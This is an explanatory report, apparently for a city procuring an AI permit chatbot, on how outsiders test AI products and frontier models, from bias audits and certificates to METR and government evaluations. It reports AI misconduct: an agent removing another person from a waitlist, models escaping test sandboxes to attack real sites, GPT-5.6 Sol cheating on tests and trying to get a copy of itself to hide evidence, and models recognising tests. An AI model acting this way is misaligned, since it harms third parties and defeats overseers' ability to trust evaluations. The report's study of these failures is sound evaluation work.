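Published accounts usually contain much less detail than the full report. The pilot produced case studies about how the testers worked, and some testers held back details of their attack methods for commercial reasons. Before the work begins, a buyer who wants the findings should secure a right to the full report, including the retest results.

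### What the tests cover and what they miss

Seven subjects come up often in proposals from testing firms, and each test has limits that the city should ask about.

| Subject | How a firm can test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare answers with ones that experts have agreed | Rules that change after the test |
| Bias | Compare results for different groups | Decisions staff make before and after the software runs |
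| Privacy | Try to extract other people's data | Who at the vendor can read stored conversations |
| Harmful output | Use standard prompts and hostile conversations | Insults that only a local reader would recognise |
| Prompt injection | Hide instructions in documents | Documents from sources outside the scope |
| Misuse of tools | Compare each action with the permissions granted | Faults in other companies' connected systems |
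| Behaviour under load | Send many requests at once | Bottlenecks that exist only in the live service |

Few firms test all seven in one engagement. In the Singaporean pilot, only a handful of clients listed security or leaks of private data among their main risks, and the pilot's eight categories of risk did not include behaviour under load. Testers also ran out of time and postponed testing for some risks that clients considered important. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks in Singapore's draft starter kit as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. A vendor who followed that list could still know nothing about the product's bias or its behaviour under load.

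Agents were also rare, with only three of the 17 applications using a model to direct a chain of actions. Singapore has since published a separate toolkit for testing them. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that it covers the tools an agent uses, the information it reads, the decisions it makes along the way and whether it stays within its permissions. One incident cited at the launch shows why testers need to check more than the final result. When someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, it found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got the class might have marked that as a success. Similarly, a permit agent could get a resident an early inspection by cancelling a neighbour's.

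### An assurance method from Carnegie Mellon

Attacks and test questions cannot show whether anyone wanted the product. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that also examines how an organisation chose, built and introduced its system. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, intend it for outside professionals, who would ideally assess the system at several points in its life.

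The method has four parts: a responsibility matrix, an interview protocol, a maturity matrix and a template for the final report. The responsibility matrix sets out who should be involved at each stage, from deciding whether to use AI to monitoring it in service. It covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects. The interview protocol supplies questions for each of these groups. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then uses the maturity matrix to rate what they show.

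An assessor using the maturity matrix rates each subject twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One subject is whether the system suits the organisation's existing work. For the process rating, the assessor would ask whether the city studied how clerks now answer permit questions and got their agreement to any changes. For the outcome rating, the assessor would ask whether the chatbot fits that work. The two ratings can differ, since a city could consult everyone and still end up with a chatbot that makes the queue longer.

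The whole system then gets one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate it.
2. The assessor had access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The first grade is a good idea. If a vendor withholds its test data, that has to appear at the top of the report, so nobody can mistake the missing evidence for a pass.

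Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first tagged business documents at a large private firm. They interviewed four employees and heard that leaders had pushed for the project largely to show they were doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing and never entered service. The second system helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. In seven interviews, they learned that three successive teams had worked on it, and that a user who wanted concrete information about its effects on people had no way to get it.

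These findings are useful, and interviewing users early would have cost far less than the failed tagging tool. But the findings are weak evidence for the full method. The researchers based the maturity matrix partly on their interviews about the first system, so it was almost certain to fit that system. Both trials examined past work, and neither collected the systems' data, performance results or documentation. On the method's own scale, access this limited would seem to fall in the first grade, inadequate access. Nobody has yet shown that following the recommendations gives organisations better systems.

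Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also gave their views on the method after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it comprehensive and usable, but one found it too high-level, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. The researchers report these doubts openly. The US standards institute NIST and the accounting firm PwC helped to fund the research. PwC sells AI testing, which is a reason to want trials by people with no stake in the market.

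### The audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send employers a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), the auditing firm Eticas examines whether this process treats different groups equally.

The auditors followed a vacancy through seven stages. An employer submits it, the agency assigns an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst runs a search, TalentClue returns profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and decides.

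Eticas had about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Each record also gave the candidate's sex, age, country of origin and education, the job's sector and pay, and how far the candidate got. This was far more information than an outsider could get by using the platform. TalentClue did not disclose how it matches and ranks people or whether it had tested for bias, and the agency didn't know.

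The first result looked reassuring. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. The auditors then compared how often women and men reached the shortlist for different kinds of job, using the disparate impact ratio:

ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the reference group

For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the ratio was 7.43% / 9.45%, or 0.79. American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. European and Spanish law set no such threshold, and the auditors used 0.80 only as a benchmark.

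| Kind of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did about as well as men for part-time and low-paid work but worse for other work. They were also matched with vacancies whose minimum salaries were €1,147 lower on average than those for men, and the auditors still found a gap within 15 of 20 sectors. Among people aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women.

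The audited data included no one over 55, though this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them from the data before the audit. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age without recording when they did. The agency could address this immediately by switching those filters off or logging every use.

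The audit cannot show why the gaps exist. It had no data on candidates' skills, qualifications or work experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. Nobody had recorded the analysts' search terms, their reasons for rejecting people or the profiles that TalentClue left out. The agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions either, so the reassuring hiring figure may also be based on incomplete records. The funding terms limited the audit to bias, so Eticas noted possible problems with privacy and governance but did not measure them.

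Some of the findings about small groups need care. The agency shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% of men, and sent none to employers. But there were only 285 such entries, and one person can account for many entries. Even Spanish candidates were sent to employers in only about 0.5% of cases, so at that rate there would be about a 23% chance that none of 285 entries would be sent. The paper also gives the number of non-EU candidates as 242 and the share sent to employers as 0.077%. One person in 242 would be 0.41%, so the two figures cannot describe the same group.

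The main finding, that equal totals can hide unequal treatment, does not depend on these details. An audit of the totals alone would have passed the system. The difference for full-time jobs is large and is based on a great many records, although the repeated candidates make the statistical tests look more certain than they are.

An employer relying on a 2017 audit in 2022 would have had badly out-of-date information. Over that period, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved. Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations need continuous monitoring in addition to occasional audits. Auditing firms would profit from that, but the figures support it.

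Before it signed the contract, Barcelona Activa could have asked for TalentClue's bias tests and for logs of every search, and the next buyer could do the same.

### What a report or certificate attests

A vendor may offer the city several documents that all seem to mean "independently checked". They attest very different things.

| Document | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
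| Red-team report | Failures that these testers found in this version | Failures they missed or did not look for |
| NSS Labs product test | How well a protection product resists a common set of attacks | Whether the AI system behind it gives good answers |
| AIUC-1 certificate | That an agent met the standard's requirements when tested | Whether it does its main job well |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That an organisation has a system for managing its AI | How any one product performs |

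A red-team report is the most specific kind of outside test report, but it is of little use unless it states the scope of the testing and the number of attempts. If a firm spent two days on the permit chatbot and found nothing, the city has learned only that this firm couldn't find a flaw in two days.

Testing products the same way makes them easier to compare. NSS Labs, a security testing company, has published a method for testing products that sit around an AI model and try to block attacks or unsafe actions. It covers prompt injection, filter evasion, harmful or unauthorised output, tool use, record-keeping, resilience under stress and the effect on speed. Speed matters because a filter that stops every attack may still be unusable if it adds ten seconds to each answer. NSS Labs developed the method with major companies in the market it will test. Those companies know the products, but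 buyers should check that the tests include attacks the companies would rather avoid. NSS Labs had not yet published any test reports when it announced the method.

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, with links to the insurance industry. *We now have the AI benchmarking tools, but are they enough?* (Walsh, 2026) explains that agents undergo an outside audit and thousands of simulated attacks, and are re-evaluated every quarter. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and misuse that harms society. Walsh, writing for a professional body for analysts, would choose a certified product over an uncertified one but warns that the certificate doesn't show whether the agent will succeed at its business task. A certified agent that handles permits could resist every attack and still quote the wrong fee. An update to the underlying model could also change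 the agent's behaviour the day after an evaluation.

Walsh also objects that the same company writes the standard, judges compliance and sells the insurance. Walsh compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which were paid by the companies they rated. The comparison is only partly fair, because an insurer that certifies bad agents has to pay when they cause damage, whereas the agencies did not cover investors' losses. The insurer therefore has much more reason to be strict about harms the policy covers than about other harms. The city should read the policy's exclusions alongside the certificate and ask which firm carried out the audit.

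ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest to misread, because it is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) describes requirements for setting up, running and continually improving a management system. In November 2025 BSI (2025), the British standards body, announced that the UK's national accreditation service had accredited it to certify organisations against the standard. When BSI certifies a vendor, the accreditor has checked BSI and BSI has checked the vendor's management, but neither check requires anyone to test the chatbot's answers to permit questions. The certificate is still some evidence that the vendor will have a person responsible for complaints and a procedure for updates.

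No equivalent international standard yet exists for testing the products themselves. In April 2026, Singapore proposed one for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

### Who pays, and who checks the testers

Vendors often pay for tests of their own products. The tester's next contract then depends on the company it is judging, and the vendor can narrow the test's scope, withhold a bad report, or hire another tester. If a bad product has a 20% chance of passing any one test, a vendor that commissions three independent tests has about a 49% chance of getting at least one pass to show customers.

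Rules that require an audit don't remove the problem. New York City makes employers commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had published one, and 96% of the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. Perhaps nearly all the tools were fair, but employers with worse results also had reason not to publish them.

The city can pay for the test, or let the vendor pay while the city chooses the firm, approves the scope and receives the report directly. It should also ask the vendor to list every outside test of the product in the past two years. The vendor could lie, but lying in a bid is riskier for it than not mentioning a report no one asked about.

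The quality of testers varies, and a buyer has few ways to judge it. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market in 2024 and called the quality of their services unclear. Existing certificates for assurance skills come from bodies that the national accreditation service has not accredited. Even an experienced firm can get basic statistics wrong. In an article for the Singaporean pilot's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The formula for a run of clean tests gives the right number:

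(1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.0001

n ≈ 92,000

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63%. A client that relied on the published figure would run about a ninth of the tests it needed.

In its roadmap for improving the market, the British government favours professional certification or registration for individual assurers as a first step. It considers it too early to rely on certifying their methods or accrediting their firms, because the technical standards are immature. Certification can also be slow, and typically took six months to a year for security products under an older scheme called the Common Criteria. The government promised a consortium to develop the profession, a framework of the skills it needs, work on what information assurers should get, and an £11 million fund for new testing methods.

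The consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework and a map of the information that assurers need from clients. These tasks prepare for a certification scheme, so in December 2026 a British buyer still has to judge testers largely for itself. The roadmap includes little about who should pay testers.

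Access may improve sooner. The UK government points to secure environments where a tester can examine a system without taking away confidential material, and its AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Such arrangements matter most for the models themselves, which government institutes and non-profits test under separate agreements with developers. A permit vendor worried about its trade secrets could more simply let testers work on the vendor's computers.

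Singapore's AI Verify Foundation already accredits testing firms through its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and depends on a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity. The first five firms, named in October 2026, had all taken part in an earlier pilot. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation applies only to particular kinds of testing, so a firm that has shown it can test chatbots may not have shown it can test agents. The foundation also warns buyers that an accredited firm's test does not cover later updates, differences in how a customer deploys the product or problems with connected systems, so the buyer has to deal with any remaining risk.

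Buyers elsewhere can use criteria from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises its advice on choosing a red-team provider. Good signs include:

- attacks that run over several turns of conversation and that someone else can reproduce;
- tests designed for the client's product, which turn up new problems;
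- people who check the serious findings;
- reports that explain what each failure would mean for the business.

OWASP warns against firms that present a stock list of jailbreaks as original work, promise complete coverage or one-click testing, or give a score without explaining it. For agents, it also warns against testers who look only at the agent's text and ignore its actions. Buyers should ask how long the firm keeps their data, who can see it and whether the firm passes any of it to another AI company. The last question is easy to forget when the firm uses another company's model to judge the results.

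These criteria are sensible, but they mostly help a buyer reject bad firms. To estimate how much a plausible firm misses, the city could ask the vendor to plant ten known faults in the test copy, such as a wrong fee or a file the chatbot should not be able to open. If the firm finds six of the ten and also three real faults, it has probably missed about two other real ones, provided the planted faults were about as hard to find as the real ones.

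## How do outsiders test frontier models before release?

A firm hired by the city would test the chatbot, but other outsiders may have tested the underlying model months earlier, before its developer released it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do some of this work, as do non-profits such as METR, which studies what AI agents can do without human help. They need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Their main concern is whether the model could help someone do great harm or cause it on its own.

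### What the testers look for

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) is one of the fullest accounts of this kind of testing. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its testers check whether a model gives real help with chemical or biological weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether it can carry out long chains of actions in ways that limit human oversight. They also study how the model affects people, such as by manipulating their beliefs, and try to get past its safeguards.

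Governments have an advantage in some of this work because the information it requires is often secret. To design a useful test of biological risk, for example, a tester has to know which steps stop an amateur from making a weapon. Microsoft, which has agreements with both governments' institutes, also describes this advantage in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

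UK AISI's cheapest method is to ask the model a large set of questions and have an AI model grade the answers against experts' marking guides. This covers many areas but doesn't resemble real use, so UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from it alone. In agent tests, the model gets tools and a longer task. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the agent has to find something hidden in a target computer system and a program can score the attempt. Expert red teamers either take the model through the steps of a set scenario or give it a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far it gets. These sessions take so much effort that testers usually run each scenario only once.

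UK AISI also runs uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Suppose 12 of 40 novices can fix a harmless laboratory procedure using search, and 22 of 40 can do so with the model. The uplift is 55% − 30%, or 25 percentage points. In these studies, a large uplift is a warning sign. The method is still unsettled, and NIST, the US standards institute, is taking public comments on a draft guide to uplift studies until February 2027.

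Testers also try to find the most a model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. They reword prompts, add software tools, give the model extra training and break its safeguards. UK AISI says it is far from getting as much out of a model as a determined attacker could.

Testing a model without its safeguards is itself risky. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet from test environments. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and its test environment had accidentally given the models false information. Like the Medicare breach, these incidents harmed people who had no part in the test.

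UK AISI's 2024 plan divides the work into tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Tailored attacks, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, possibly an uplift study | Several weeks |

When a result in one tier is worrying or surprising, testers move on to the next. This saves effort, but a dangerous model that looks ordinary in the automated tests may never get the thorough ones. UK AISI calls it an open question how far the automated tests can replace the thorough ones.

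In an early joint evaluation, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests. The evaluation covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards worked.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR both the final version of the model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without some of the usual restrictions), along with access to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding agent and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

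METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR gives the model software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the horizon and *b* a number for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, METR's curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

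When a task's length *t* equals the model's horizon *h*, the model has a one-half chance of finishing the task. A model with a ten-hour horizon will usually finish a one-hour task and usually fail a hundred-hour one. The hours describe the task's difficulty, and the model may finish much faster.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

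| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take an expert 30 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the testers discard the cheating attempts, the rate is two out of five, or 40%. Only the 70% figure suggests a horizon longer than 30 hours. Discarding attempts also leaves less data. METR had no attempts left for several of its most informative long tasks, so the top of its interval is nearly six years of full-time work.

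METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but relying on the developer's own scores makes an outside evaluation less independent.

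METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and disclosed the behaviour, and so would probably catch something worse. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes the behavioural evidence hard to use, because both more and less visible misbehaviour could be reasons to worry. METR acknowledged that a traditional test before release cannot settle the question, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

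METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

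METR accepts no payment for such work, though developers give it access and free use of their models, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists there, from March 2023 to September 2026, it did three without the developer's involvement. All three tested Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, which METR could download and test without needing permission.

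### The British and American institutes

The American institute has had three names, any of which might appear in a vendor's brochure. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is still part of NIST.

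NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including whether they contain backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control them). It represents American interests abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome, so it promotes the American industry whose models it tests.

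CAISI's tests have led to changes in products. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* reported that the centre, working with UK AISI, had found security problems in both companies' systems, and that both companies had published accounts of their improvements. These reports all come from organisations that took part in the work, but a developer has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

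The centre has also evaluated Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NIST lists work on several models from DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' tests of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July.

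The timing of a test matters because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, and users can train away its refusals. Defenders who are warned before publication have some time to prepare, whereas a month later they would mostly be learning about a risk that already exists.

These evaluations can help a buyer whose vendor has built a cheap product on a Chinese model. But the centre's duties include securing American dominance of international standards, which could make it more inclined to find fault with foreign models. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 assessment offers some protection against such bias, as does any test that others can repeat on the same downloaded model.

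The centre's independence from the White House is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. The request alone doesn't show that anyone changed or suppressed a test result. But an informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to examine, and a developer with influence in the White House might now be able to reach the people who judge its models. Mahmood wants Congress to give the centre a firmer legal basis, which could make such arrangements harder, though he argues for it on other grounds.

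### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It set up a separate, classified process for testing whether new models can carry out cyberattacks. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu, sets out how the process works:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability.
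2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under that standard.
3. The government asks participating developers to give it access to those models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them.
4. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, then get early access.

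Developers can decline to take part in the US framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration finished the framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. A White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

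The government's reasons are fairly easy to understand. The order's title names both innovation and security as goals, and a voluntary scheme avoids delaying companies that the administration wants to keep ahead of Chinese rivals. Secrecy is also plausibly useful, because public hacking tests could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models on them, which would make the scores meaningless. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers than a university laboratory does. Early access to a model also gives power companies and others time to find weaknesses in their own systems.

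Liu accepts the order's goals. Her main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Suppose ten of the benchmark's 50 hacking tasks are faulty and no model can solve them. A model that solves the other 40 scores 80%. If the threshold is 85%, the government will not classify that model as dangerous, even though it solved every task that could be solved. METR's evaluation shows that scoring decisions can matter just as much, but METR published all three of its figures. If the benchmark were classified, the public would not know that there had been such a decision to make.

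Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from among its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently have no public standard for judging whether they qualify or why a competitor did.

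The proposal would probably catch technical errors, though Liu acknowledges that it would take more time and money. It is less convincing as a source of independence, because the Defense Department sponsors several of these centres and also includes the NSA, whose work they would be checking. The centres could at least check the benchmark before any model arrives, leaving the 30 days free for testing.

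Thirty days is also short for a thorough examination. On UK AISI's timetable, testers could finish the light and standard tiers in that time, but a full round of expert red teaming could run past the deadline unless they began it immediately. The order's tests cover only hacking, which makes the limit more workable but means a model could complete the process without anyone having tested it on pathogens.

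### Testers inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do damage while the developer is still using it internally. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack arose during development, long before a final test would have taken place. Apollo adds that the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot judge by sending questions to the model, and that models increasingly recognise tests.

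In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like" access. The results differ.

Anthropic's scheme began first. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

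METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removals and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore lack most of the evidence they would need to check METR's conclusions.

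METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a conclusion that a company with a veto over its evaluators would have had good reason to block.

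In November, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each has its own agreement with OpenAI and publishes its own reports, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms of outside testing. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended). They will see raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier tests, and at least one model OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the participating staff. If OpenAI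 refuses a request for access, Transluce will report the refusal and how it affects the conclusions.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo have four months to examine whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. They will study whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning could detect it.

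| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six staff | Six weeks | Six staff for four months |
| Subject | The company's risks, including faster AI research | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models undermining control |
| What it may publish | Its conclusions, without a company veto | Results on released models only | Reports that explain the limits of its access |
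| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,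 welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He agrees, however, that it does not meet the promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September.

The critics are right about the promise, but the narrower work could still be valuable. Transluce will examine the kind of test that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and everyone who relies on OpenAI's system cards needs to know if its tests miss deception.

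Transluce's most serious restriction is that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its pilot had covered GPT-6.1 Astra, Transluce could not have told the public what it found. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them, but outsiders would have to trust that committee to act.

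Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The November reports provide evidence about access, but it is too early to know whether a company would delay a release because an embedded evaluator objected.

### The White House accord

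On 29 September 2026 Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent board committee should oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed.

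The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, the measures might eventually become law.

It also had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date they should have internal safety teams and a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

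The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. This could work well if the auditors help find gaps in the draft standards. But each company could also write an easy standard and then pay an auditor to confirm that the company meets it. The accord calls for regular meetings on shared standards, which might reduce that risk.

The deadline may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" and both companies linked their embedded evaluators to it. The deadline matters more for signatories that have given outsiders less access. Google and Meta, for example, took part in the month-long exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR assessed the risks from agents that four developers were using internally. An auditor with a continuing role could follow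 up on what METR found.

### What a buyer can infer

The permit vendor might tell the city that "government experts and independent researchers" tested its model. If this is true, someone other than the developer has looked for severe dangers and may have got the developer to fix some. The city should not treat the testing as approval, though. UK AISI considers the science not yet mature enough for outside tests to certify that a system is safe, and neither METR's evaluations nor CAISI's voluntary tests license a model for sale.

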